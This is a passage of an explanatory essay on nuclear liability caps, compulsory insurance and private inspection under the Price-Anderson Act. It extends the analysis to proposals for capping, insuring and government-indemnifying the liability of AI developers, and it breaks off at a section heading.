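Now suppose there is no cap, but the company with $2 million must buy $10 million of insurance. If the insurer can see which measures the company takes and sets the premium to match, the company faces the costs in the last column and takes all three. If the insurer can't see them, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, so the company doesn't even hire the watchman. The chance of an explosion is then 4%, compared with 3% if the company had no insurance. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a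 $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might skip extra inspections or staff training that its insurer couldn't observe, though it might have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk.

A cap can also be combined with compulsory insurance, as it is under the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose the company with $2 million must insure up to a cap of $6 million, and the insurer can observe its care. The company will then install sprinklers, which it would not do under unlimited liability without insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this argument to defend a cap set well above what companies could pay themselves. But the improvement comes from the insurance, and the cap is still why the company leaves out the separate sheds. The cap therefore needs another justification, such as insurers refusing to sell a larger policy. Shavell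 (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that some people could not afford the premium for full cover even though their activity is worth more than the harm it would cause.

A cap weakens the incentive to be safe less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. If a court would regard all three measures as reasonable care, the company can spend $130,000 on them and owe nothing after an explosion. Under a $6 million cap, its cheapest careless choice costs $170,000, so it takes all three. With only $2 million to lose, it would still choose to be careless, because that would cost $70,000. Almost all states now apply strict liability to nuclear accidents, so the table, which assumes strict liability, is usually the better guide for reactors.

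Limited liability can also keep open a business that should close. If the warehouse earns $150,000 a year before safety and accident costs, an owner with $2 million at stake makes a profit of $80,000. Yet even with the best safety measures, the warehouse would cost society $230,000 a year. Similarly, Shavell writes that a utility might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

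### What a reactor owner has at stake

Once claims exceed the site's insurance, the company whose reactor failed pays, for each reactor it owns, a little over one cent of each further dollar. An owner with one reactor would pay less than 1% of the damage after a $5 billion accident, and 0.17% after a $100 billion one. Earth Track points out that spreading the payments over several years also lowers their present value. At 5% interest, seven yearly payments totaling $165.9 million are worth about $145 million when the first is due.

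Once damage passes $16.3 billion, the owner goes from paying about one cent of each further dollar to paying nothing. If Congress removed the cap but kept the equal shares, the owner would owe about $1.05 billion after a $100 billion accident, still only about 1% of the damage. For accidents below the cap, only insurance and equal sharing make the owner's bill smaller than the harm its reactor caused.

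An owner's losses on site are much larger than its retrospective premiums. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly six times the most that an owner now owes in premiums for one reactor. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes other costs to the plant's owner, General Public Utilities. The company arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity, and regulators did not let it charge customers for the interest. Until the undamaged reactor next door restarted in October 1985, the company could not earn a return on it, and customers did not have to contribute to the cleanup.

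The risk of losing the plant is therefore probably a much stronger financial deterrent than public liability. This deterrent is weaker than in 1979, because the insurance that owners must now carry would pay for a similar cleanup. State regulators may also let an owner recover some of its losses from customers. But the owner would still lose years of income while owing money on a reactor that no longer ran.

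This deterrent is incomplete because an owner loses its reactor whether the public suffers $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. Suppose a meltdown has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, would cost the owner $3 billion on site after insurance, and would do $20 billion of damage to the public. A new pump would halve the chance of a meltdown. A filter would trap most of the radioactive material and cut public damage to $1 billion, but it would not prevent a meltdown.

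| Average saving per year | Pump | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, on site | $150,000 | nothing |
| Owner, in retrospective premiums | $8,300 | $16,000 |
| Everyone else, in public damage | about $1 million | about $1.9 million |

If the pump and the filter each cost $100,000 a year, the owner will buy the pump to protect its own plant and leave out the filter, though the filter does more for the public. Building a reactor far from a city presents the same problem, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), make a similar point about the period after an accident begins. Once damage passes the cap, liability gives the owner no further reason to stop the accident from getting worse.

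Only a regulator can readily fill this gap. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For reactors, the limits on what an owner could pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation, because the damage could exceed any owner's assets and a cancer may appear decades later. The owner's better knowledge of its own plant favours liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally best, because regulators have imperfect information and companies cannot always pay.

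The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), doubts that regulation can make up for weak liability. He argues that owners would always have some room to cut corners unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) practically ran the plants. He quotes the economist Ralph Winter, who testified in a Canadian court case in which the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar cap. Winter cited an internal memo showing that the utility Ontario Hydro had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. He concluded that the cap raised the risk of an accident, but said nobody could calculate by how much.

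### Evidence from owners' decisions

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required owners to install better control-room displays, improve their emergency procedures and build emergency response centres, but it set no common deadline. In their 1987 paper, Dubin and Rothwell simulated how long an owner would wait to comply. They assumed that the new equipment would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. They also assumed that it would cost $17 million at first and become cheaper as other owners installed it, which gave each owner a reason to delay.

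| Maximum retrospective premium per reactor | Wait if every owner pays the same | Wait if the equipment earns a 30% discount |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

Raising the flat premium from $5 million to $105 million makes owners act less than five months sooner. The 30% discount at the higher level makes them act almost three years sooner.

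The difference arises because owners pay for accidents at any plant. The equipment lowers the chance of an accident at the owner's own reactor by 0.003 percentage points a year, which reduces the expected cost of the $105 million premium by about $3,000 a year. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident somewhere is about 3% a year, so a $31.5 million discount on the premium is worth about $945,000 a year.

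This supports charging owners according to their risk, but the simulation probably exaggerates the effect. It assumes that any accident would lead to the full payment and that owners could not pass it on to customers. No US accident has yet led to a retrospective premium, so 3% a year looks too high. Even so, Congress chose the weaker method in 1988, when it raised the premium but made it the same for every reactor.

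Dubin and Rothwell also studied when owners actually installed the new displays, which a simulation cannot show. Owners installed them sooner at plants with more equipment failures and operator errors that caused long shutdowns. This suggests that owners respond to risk, although the NRC may also have put more pressure on those plants. The finding does not test the effect of the cap, because the cap was the same for every plant.

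Neither study isolates the effect of the cap on safety, and Heyes wrote in 2002 that there were "little or no hard empirical results" on the question. The effect is hard to test because every large American reactor has the same cap, so there is no uncapped group for comparison. The cap rose in the 1980s, but safety rules were also changing after Three Mile Island, and serious accidents are too rare to show a trend. Canada had a much lower cap, C$75 million, but it also had a different reactor design and regulator. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that the cap is harmless.

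### What the cap is worth to the industry

The cap saves owners the cost of insuring against larger accidents. Heyes reports that another economist, Benjamin Zycher, denied in 1992 that this was a subsidy, because no accident had ever exceeded the cap. Heyes replies that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would benefit whether or not he crashed. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes Geoffrey Rothwell as writing in 2002 that there had been "no direct subsidy" under the Act. That is true in that taxpayers have not paid for a commercial accident above the cap, but it does not address Heyes's point that owners benefit even without an accident.

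Estimating the saving requires knowing the probability of an accident of each size. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) inferred the risk of smaller accidents from premiums for the first $160 million of cover, and took the probability of the worst ones from an NRC estimate. It then fitted a curve to both and calculated the average damage above the cap.

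Their estimate was far too high because they misread the insurance policy, according to Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. Dubin and Rothwell treated it as covering only accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. In fact it covered the first $160 million of any accident, however large. If f(q) is the yearly probability density for an accident that does q million dollars of damage, the corrected curve must meet two conditions:

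- ∫₁¹⁶⁰ q f(q) dq + 160 ∫₁₆₀^∞ f(q) dq = 0.28, which means that insurers expect to pay $280,000 per reactor a year;
- the chance of an accident that does at least $10 billion of damage is 8 in 10 million a year.

The second term in the first condition limits how frequent large accidents can be. Each accident above $160 million would cost insurers the full $160 million, so about one such accident every 570 reactor-years would use up the whole $280,000. Under the mistaken reading, the premium set no such limit.

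The table converts the estimates into cents per kilowatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time. The dollar figures come from different years, so small differences between them mean little.

| Estimate | Cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million | 0.8¢ |
| Dubin and Rothwell | about $7 billion | $21 million | 0.3¢ |
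| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million | 0.2¢ |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | about $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.03¢ |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $10 billion | $0.6 million | 0.008¢ |

The last estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), which relied on engineering studies instead of premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It assumed liability of $5 million per death and $2.5 million per injury. The resulting estimate was less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

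The Congressional Budget Office's published figures do not produce its estimate of $600,000 a year. An accident that does about $500 billion of damage 3 times in 100 million years causes an average of $15,000 of damage a year. Either the calculation included other accidents that the text leaves out, or one of the figures is wrong. The office warned against treating the result as a precise estimate.

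Estimates of the subsidy from the liability cap also tend to be larger when they are based on insurance premiums rather than engineering studies. In 1987 Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the average premium implied a severe release about once in 110 reactor-years, a probability at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. Either the insurance was very expensive to administer or insurers thought reactors were more dangerous than the NRC did.

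The subsidy estimate depends even more on the assumed size of the worst accident. When Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied their method to a Canadian reactor, the subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year, depending on which expert view of the worst case they used. With the probability fixed at 1 in a million, raising the worst-case damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion increased the subsidy from C$0.67 million to C$164 million. Yet a C$100 billion accident with that probability adds only C$100,000 a year to average damage. Most of the C$164 million must therefore come from the shape of the fitted curve, which accident records cannot confirm.

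By 2002 Heyes had lost confidence in both his own estimate and the one he had corrected. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk, and he wrote that "no such person exists". He suggested the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5¢ to 30¢ per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range is not credible, because it comes to about $2.4 billion per reactor a year. Across 100 reactors, that would pay for roughly two $100 billion accidents every year. His article also puts the corrected estimate at 2¢ to 3¢ per kilowatt-hour, about a hundred times what $2.3 million a year implies.

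The subsidy under today's cap depends mainly on how often one expects an accident whose damage far exceeds the cap. A $100 billion accident would exceed it by $83.7 billion. That excess would average about $84,000 per reactor a year if such an accident happened once in a million reactor-years, and $8.4 million if it happened once in 10,000.

All these figures measure the cost that the cap shifts from the nuclear industry to the public. They leave out the cost that equal sharing shifts from one owner to the others, so a small subsidy does not mean that each owner has a strong incentive to be safe.

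### Arguments over keeping the cap

Atomic Insights, a blog that supports nuclear power, argues that the public would be worse off without the Act, because a company's liability would end when it went bankrupt. This is a strong argument for the fund, but not for limiting what a wealthy owner pays. Without the Act, a utility with $20 billion of other assets could lose much more than the $166 million it would now owe for an accident at its own reactor.

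An economist quoted in Econlib (2016) gives a different defence of the cap. He argues that if victims could always collect in full, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors, and an accident would do more damage. The logic is sound, but the cap probably has very little effect on where people settle, since few consider whether damage from an accident might exceed $16.3 billion when they choose a home. The argument also doesn't justify limiting what owners pay, because the government could fine an owner for damage above the cap without giving the money to victims.

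Trout argues that very high liability would mainly lead companies to do less of a risky activity rather than do it more carefully. He suggests, without data, that this happens with caps much above about $200 billion. Even if he is right, that is about twelve times the present nuclear cap of $16.3 billion, so his argument gives little support for a cap that low.

Critics question whether the nuclear industry still needs liability protection. Heyes accepts that it made sense in the 1950s, when nuclear power was new, but by 2002 the industry was decades old. Vice President Dick Cheney had said that without renewal of the Act "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Heyes replies that this may be true, but the government still has to show that the plants are worth building. If it wants to support them, he would prefer a cash payment that left the incentive to be safe intact.

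The best reply to Heyes is that other power plants do not pay for all the harm they cause either. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a 1992 estimate that Ontario's coal plants imposed costs of 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour on other people, even with equipment to clean their smoke. Their own estimate for nuclear power was usually below 1 cent. Removing the cap while coal plants still polluted for free could push utilities towards the more harmful fuel. But this argument supports helping nuclear power in general, whereas the cap gives the most help to the reactors that could do the most damage. It does nothing for a plant whose worst accident would cost $10 billion and helps most when a plant is near a large city, where the damage could reach $100 billion.

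## Inspection by insurers and by other operators

Insurers and the owners of other reactors would pay most of the bill for a large accident, up to the cap, so they have a reason to check how carefully each plant is run.

Suppose ten fireworks companies agree to share the cost of any explosion equally. One of them has a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would do $5 million of damage, and an inspection costing $5,000 a year would halve that chance. The inspection would cut the group's losses by $25,000 a year on average, but each company's share of the saving would be only $2,500, so no company would pay for the inspection alone. All ten would gain if they hired an inspector together and split the cost.

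Reactor owners have two main private inspectors, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). ANI is the pool that writes the primary layer of liability insurance. The industry founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

### How ANI sets and refunds premiums

ANI still has too few accidents on record to calculate premiums from them, so it relies mainly on the judgement of its underwriters, the staff who decide what to insure and at what price. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, the report to Congress that Hanson approved, list the six characteristics that ANI considers:

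| Characteristic | What ANI considers | Can the owner change it once the plant is running? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Boiling water, pressurized water or gas-cooled | No |
| Use | Power, testing, training or research | Rarely |
| Size | Heat output | Slightly |
| Location | Nearby population and property values, earthquakes, weather | No |
| Containment | Whether a structure fully encloses the reactor | Hardly |
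| Operating history | Releases, unusual events, record with the regulator | Yes |

Size and location usually affect the premium most. ANI also compares each reactor's operating history with those of all the others it insures, then gives a discount or adds a charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that ANI's inspections produce an "Engineering Rating Factor" for this purpose.

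The average premium for a one-reactor site was $987,000 in 2019 and about $1.1 million in 2025. Additional reactors at a site cost less to insure because they share one policy limit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the average across all sites in 2025 was about $1.5 million.

These premiums give owners only a weak reason to be careful. If ANI raised a $1.1 million premium by 20% for poor operation, the owner would pay another $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in that much in five and a half hours.

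ANI also refunds part of the premium when claims are low. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve for paying claims and, after ten years, returns an amount that depends on the industry's claims record. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of the reserve payments from 2008. From 1957 to 2008, policyholders got back about 62% of what they had paid into the reserve. An owner that pays a $1.1 million premium would get back about $760,000 after ten years if ANI again returned 92% of the reserve payment.

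The refund depends on claims against the whole industry, so an owner with a perfect record can lose money because of someone else's accident. If one accident used up a $53 million refund, the loss would come to less than $1 million for each of the 58 reactor sites that ANI insured in 2019, and the owner at fault would not lose a larger share than the others.

Operators therefore bear some of the cost even when ANI pays the claims. From 2009 to 2017, policyholders paid about $640 million into the reserve, more than the $450 million in coverage that ANI then offered per site. If ANI used this money after an accident, policyholders would lose refunds. The insurers would lose investment income on the reserve, and that income is about half of what they earn from this business.

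### What ANI's engineers check

Inspectors at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) include engineers, people with experience of running reactors, and specialists in radiation protection. According to ANI's *Engineering*, they inspect plants, review unusual events and examine changes that owners plan to make. They also look at emergency plans, releases into the environment and the protection of workers. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* explains that the inspections protect the insurers by reducing risk and supplying information for setting premiums. Trout (2024) notes that ANI shares its reports and recommendations with the owners.

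ANI's members now have more of their own money at stake. In 1998 they kept 31% of the risk under each policy and passed the rest to other insurers. By 2019 they kept 66%, or about $297 million of a $450 million policy. This gives them a good reason to send engineers to plants, especially since a single meltdown could use up the whole amount.

However, ANI pays no more than the policy limit, now $500 million. A filter that cut a meltdown's public damage from $20 billion to $1 billion would save ANI nothing, because either accident would use up the policy. ANI has a strong financial reason to prevent meltdowns but much less reason to limit the damage from a severe one.

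Some of ANI's work may also reduce claims without reducing harm. Accurate records of workers' radiation doses, for example, help an owner both spot dangerous practices and defend a lawsuit. Where courts treat federal limits as the whole standard of care, an insurer can save money by proving that a release stayed within them. Under strict liability that proof helps much less, so the insurer has more reason to want a smaller release.

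ANI's most powerful sanction would be to refuse cover. Every large reactor must have this insurance and no other pool sells it, so a refusal could threaten the plant's licence. But refusal would suit only a very serious problem, and an insurer worried about reactors in general may prefer to leave the business. Several members left the pool after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and another left after Fukushima.

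ANI also assesses unbuilt reactors. WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with ANI's director of specialty risk engineering, introduces insurers' engineering reviews as quietly determining whether projects go ahead. WTW is a broker advising nuclear developers on insurance, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the reviews' importance.

### The operators' own insurer and inspectors

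Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders. It covers damage to the plants themselves, which ANI's liability policies do not. It also takes on part of ANI's risk, 27.1% in 2019, or about $122 million per policy.

If one member has a serious accident, the others may have to pay for it. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* reports that NEIL can charge each member ten times its yearly premium, though it has never done so. A member that normally pays $3 million a year could be billed $30 million. NEIL employs its own nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses, and it requires every member to belong to INPO.

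That requirement makes INPO membership almost compulsory:

1. The NRC requires reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up the site after an accident.
2. NEIL is the only company that provides this insurance.
3. NEIL insures only companies that belong to INPO.

An owner that left INPO would therefore risk losing insurance that it needs to keep its reactor running.

INPO sends experienced people from other plants to inspect a member's plant. It rates what they find, keeps the rating confidential, and passes on methods that have worked elsewhere. A visiting shift manager may notice bad habits in a control room that someone who has never run a reactor would miss. The plant's staff may also speak more openly if their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

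But confidentiality also protects companies from embarrassment. People living near a plant cannot see that INPO has rated it badly, so they cannot press the owner to improve. Inspectors might also go easy on a plant whose staff will later inspect theirs. The main safeguard against such leniency is that a serious accident anywhere would cost every owner money and could turn the public against nuclear power. Rees's book on INPO (1996) is called *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

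In one case in the book, according to Trout, a utility's managers did not act on warnings from INPO. INPO then made an exception to its confidentiality and shared the warnings with the company's board of directors and the NRC. Both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

INPO could not dismiss the managers itself, but it gave the information to a board that could replace them and to a regulator that could shut the plant. The case also shows a weakness of private warnings, which these managers had felt free to ignore until other people found out. INPO could not do this often, or staff at other plants would become less willing to speak openly to its inspectors.

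### Whether private inspection made reactors safer

Rees studied how the industry regulated itself after Three Mile Island. Trout cites Rees's book and a 2022 dissertation by Gudgel for the view that INPO has been very effective. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) traces the partnership between government, insurers and power companies from the 1950s onward and considers its effect on safety.

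Historical studies like these can show how inspectors used their influence, as in the case of the two executives. They are less useful for estimating how many accidents the inspectors prevented, because so much else changed after 1979. The NRC imposed new safety requirements. Owners had just seen how much an accident could cost them, and they had reason to fear that a second would end public support for the whole industry. Any of these could have made plants safer without INPO.

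Researchers also have no American plants outside the system to compare with the rest, because NEIL's rule brings in every owner that needs its insurance. They could instead test whether, among plants with similar NRC records, those with worse INPO ratings later had more equipment failures. Because INPO keeps its ratings confidential, outsiders cannot easily do this.

Higher premiums probably explain little of any improvement in safety. ANI's premiums from the whole industry rose from $20.3 million in 1979 to $23.0 million in 1980, the first full year after the Three Mile Island accident. By 1988 they had reached $73.5 million, but with about 110 reactors operating, this was less than $700,000 per reactor. If private parties did improve safety, they probably did so through inspections and pressure on managers.

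Trout's 2025 article examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. An insurer can offset that hazard by inspecting, charging more for higher risk or demanding precautions. Trout concludes that these measures are most likely to work when accidents would be catastrophic and mainly hurt people who are not the company's customers. Trout also favours mutuals and insurers that specialize in one industry. Nuclear power fits this description closely.

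The article combines economic theory with examples. It does not measure the effect for nuclear power, but it cites more direct evidence from other fields. One study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Other research suggests that insurance reduced leaks from underground storage tanks, while insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful. These results show that insurers can reduce harm, but they are weak evidence of how much, if at all, ANI or NEIL has done so, because insurers see far more car crashes and tank leaks than reactor accidents.

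Trout also takes nuclear insurance as a sign that insurers can price some rare disasters fairly well, since the business has been profitable and the supply of cover has grown. This is weak evidence, because insurance against a disaster that happens once in 500 years will look profitable in most centuries, even if the premium is far too low. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the article says the company did not fund the research.

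### The case against regulation by insurance

Abraham and Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that they do it reliably. Trout summarizes the obstacles they describe, which are easy to see in the fireworks trade:

- An insurer that pays for research into safer storage also helps rival insurers, who pay nothing.
- A warehouse owner can take one insurer's safety advice and then buy a cheaper policy from another.
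- If an insurer demands expensive sprinklers, its customers may leave.
- If an insurer gives bad advice, the people hurt may sue it.

Insurers can even work against safety. Trout's 2025 article cites research on insurers that coached employers to avoid discrimination lawsuits without doing much to improve the workplace. In cybersecurity, some insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about data breaches hidden. Both practices can reduce what an insurer pays without making people less likely to be harmed.

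Trout replies that most of these obstacles disappear when one pool sells insurance that companies must buy. ANI has no rival that could copy its research or undercut its price, and an owner that dislikes its advice cannot buy the insurance elsewhere. The risk of being sued is also smaller, because the Price-Anderson Act's cap and insurance cover anyone who is liable for a nuclear accident, which would include an insurer whose engineers gave bad advice.

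This is a good answer to the objections about competition, but a monopoly creates its own problem. An insurer that cannot lose customers may inspect carelessly and recover the cost of claims through higher premiums or smaller refunds. Trout accepts that competition sometimes makes insurers work harder. ANI's incentive has to come instead from the possible loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in one accident. That is probably enough to make it inspect, but it does not guarantee thorough inspections.

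The two sides disagree less about nuclear power than about insurance in general. According to Trout, even sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialized insurers can be good at preventing losses. NEIL is a mutual, and ANI insures only nuclear risks. The sceptics' doubts therefore apply mainly to ordinary insurers that compete for customers in many industries.

### Why inspection suited reactors

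Reactors are few, large and impossible to move. In 2019 ANI could inspect all 98 operating reactors by visiting 58 sites, and its engineers could return to check whether an owner had followed their advice. An insurer with 50,000 small policies could not give each customer that much attention.

People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. A large reactor has a $500 million policy. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of cover, so its insurers have less reason to examine it closely, even if its design is new and untested. Companies that run reactors under contract with the Department of Energy normally buy no liability insurance, so ANI has no money at stake in their safety.

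Shared liability gave owners a reason to accept inspectors from other companies. They would all pay for a bad accident through retrospective premiums and NEIL's charges, and they would all be hurt by the damage to public trust. Without those shared losses, a well-run utility might have been happy to see a careless rival fail.

The NRC's power to act was probably the most important condition. Its insurance rule gives NEIL's membership requirement force, and its power to shut a plant made INPO's decision to share its warnings a serious threat. A private inspector that could only write to managers would have had little influence over the two executives who ignored INPO.

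Private inspectors cannot easily make up for a weaker regulator. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) coordinates with the NRC and INPO to avoid repeating their work, so it may rely on NRC inspectors to check things that its own engineers do not. If the NRC goes ahead with the 40% cut in inspection hours proposed in 2026, ANI and INPO would have to find more of the problems themselves. Owners would also take their warnings less seriously if they thought the NRC would not act on them.

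## Proposals to cap and insure AI developers' liability

AI developers have far less insurance than reactor operators. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a tenth of the policy for one reactor site. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Those insurers gain business when developers worry about being underinsured, but even a tenth of their estimates would be far more than $50 million.

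### The insurance gap in late 2026

The biggest developers could afford far more cover than anyone sells. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that they were willing to buy billions of dollars' worth, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in the registration statement for its planned share sale that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by National Law Review. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning matters mainly because insurers agree with it.

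The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is covered by ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Many insurers are now adding exclusions. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that such exclusions were a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere.

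Some insurers are also selling new policies written for AI. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one from Cowbell, available from January 2027, for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). It would help a shop whose agent sent a payment to the wrong account, but it would not address a disaster at the company that built the model.

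Insurers also struggle to price these claims because nobody knows who would have to pay them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that courts have few precedents on whether a developer or its customer pays when an AI agent causes harm.

Some industry officials want the federal government to provide a backstop. In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman expected the government to be the insurer of last resort, as he said it is for any sufficiently huge industry, "whether or not they are on paper". He did not expect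 it to sell insurance, and said, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

Both men overstated the government's role in nuclear insurance, since private companies write the policies for large reactors. Altman was also predicting a government rescue rather than asking for a law. But a written scheme at least lets the government charge for its promise to pay. If everyone expects a rescue without one, the developer gets the benefit without paying a fee or accepting an inspection.

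### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

In 2024, Trout made the first detailed proposal to adapt the nuclear system to AI. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define such events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The category resembles the extraordinary nuclear occurrence but is broader, because it includes near misses.

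After such an event, the developer's liability would be:

- strict, though the developer could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it;
- exclusive, so that victims could not collect from the developer's customers or suppliers;
- limited by a cap, with compulsory insurance.

Exclusive liability goes further than the Price-Anderson Act and is closer to Japanese nuclear law. Trout places liability on developers because they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. An airline that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can limit what the agent can do, but it cannot retrain the model. As models act more on their own, their users can do less to prevent accidents.

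Compulsory insurance would also counter what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, and five companies' estimates range from 0.2% to 3%. The company with the lowest estimate will probably invest most aggressively, so it may end up with the most powerful model. If every developer has to pay a premium that an insurer sets, the company's own estimate matters less.

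Trout's case for a cap well above what developers could pay themselves was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, cites press reports that Anthropic would go public at a valuation near $2 trillion. That is ten times $200 billion, the level above which Trout doubts that more liability would make developers more careful.

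A company's market value would fall after a disaster, and shares are not cash, but Anthropic's owners could still have far more than $200 billion to lose. A cap at that level might therefore reduce the company's incentive to be careful. The same cap would make no difference to a developer worth $5 billion, but the insurance requirement would matter a great deal.

### A government indemnity with a fee for each training run

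Because insurers can't cover every disaster, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a second scheme in which the government indemnifies developers directly. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee each time it trains a model. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are.

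The fee should match the risk. If a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the average loss is $100 million, so the developer would pay $100 million. A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be. A regular survey of experts would provide the probabilities, and it would include the developers because they know most about their own models.

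#### Paying for honest answers

The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the question is whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, assume that every expert predicts 20% will say yes, and that 35% actually do. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

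- each "yes" earns ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.56 points;
- each "no" earns ln(0.65 / 0.80) = −0.21 points.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to agree than the group predicts, and so will expect "yes" to pay more. The method works only if the expert thinks most others are answering honestly too.

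Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. If one developer's answer could cut a $100 million fee by 5%, lying would save it $5 million, and the survey would have to pay it more than that to answer honestly. Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout considers this a useful check on collusion, though it still gives developers a reason to lie. His requirement that most respondents be independent experts is a better safeguard.

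The scoring method also cannot check answers against events, so experts who all make the same mistake can earn good scores for it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

A fee based mainly on computing power has the same flaw as the nuclear indemnity fee. Two developers that train models of the same size would pay the same amount, even if one tested its model for months and the other did not test it at all. Trout mentions individual fees, which would be essential for rewarding a developer's own precautions. The experts surveyed would then have to answer questions about each company, so they would need to know a lot about its safety work.

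#### Returning the money as safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' spending on safety research. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $9 million, the total is (√9)² = $9 million, and the government adds nothing. If six developers give $1.5 million each, the total is (6 × √1.5)² = $54 million, and the government adds $45 million.

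The formula favours research that helps everyone, which a single company would be reluctant to pay for. But it is easy to abuse with only six contributors, because each could put a little money into the others' favourite projects to attract public funds. Trout therefore calls for defences against collusion.

This scheme would put taxpayers at risk. At a fee of $100 million per training run, the government would need 1,000 runs to pay for one $100 billion disaster. If the disaster came after the fiftieth run, the government would have collected only $5 billion.

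### Insurers, then the industry, then the government

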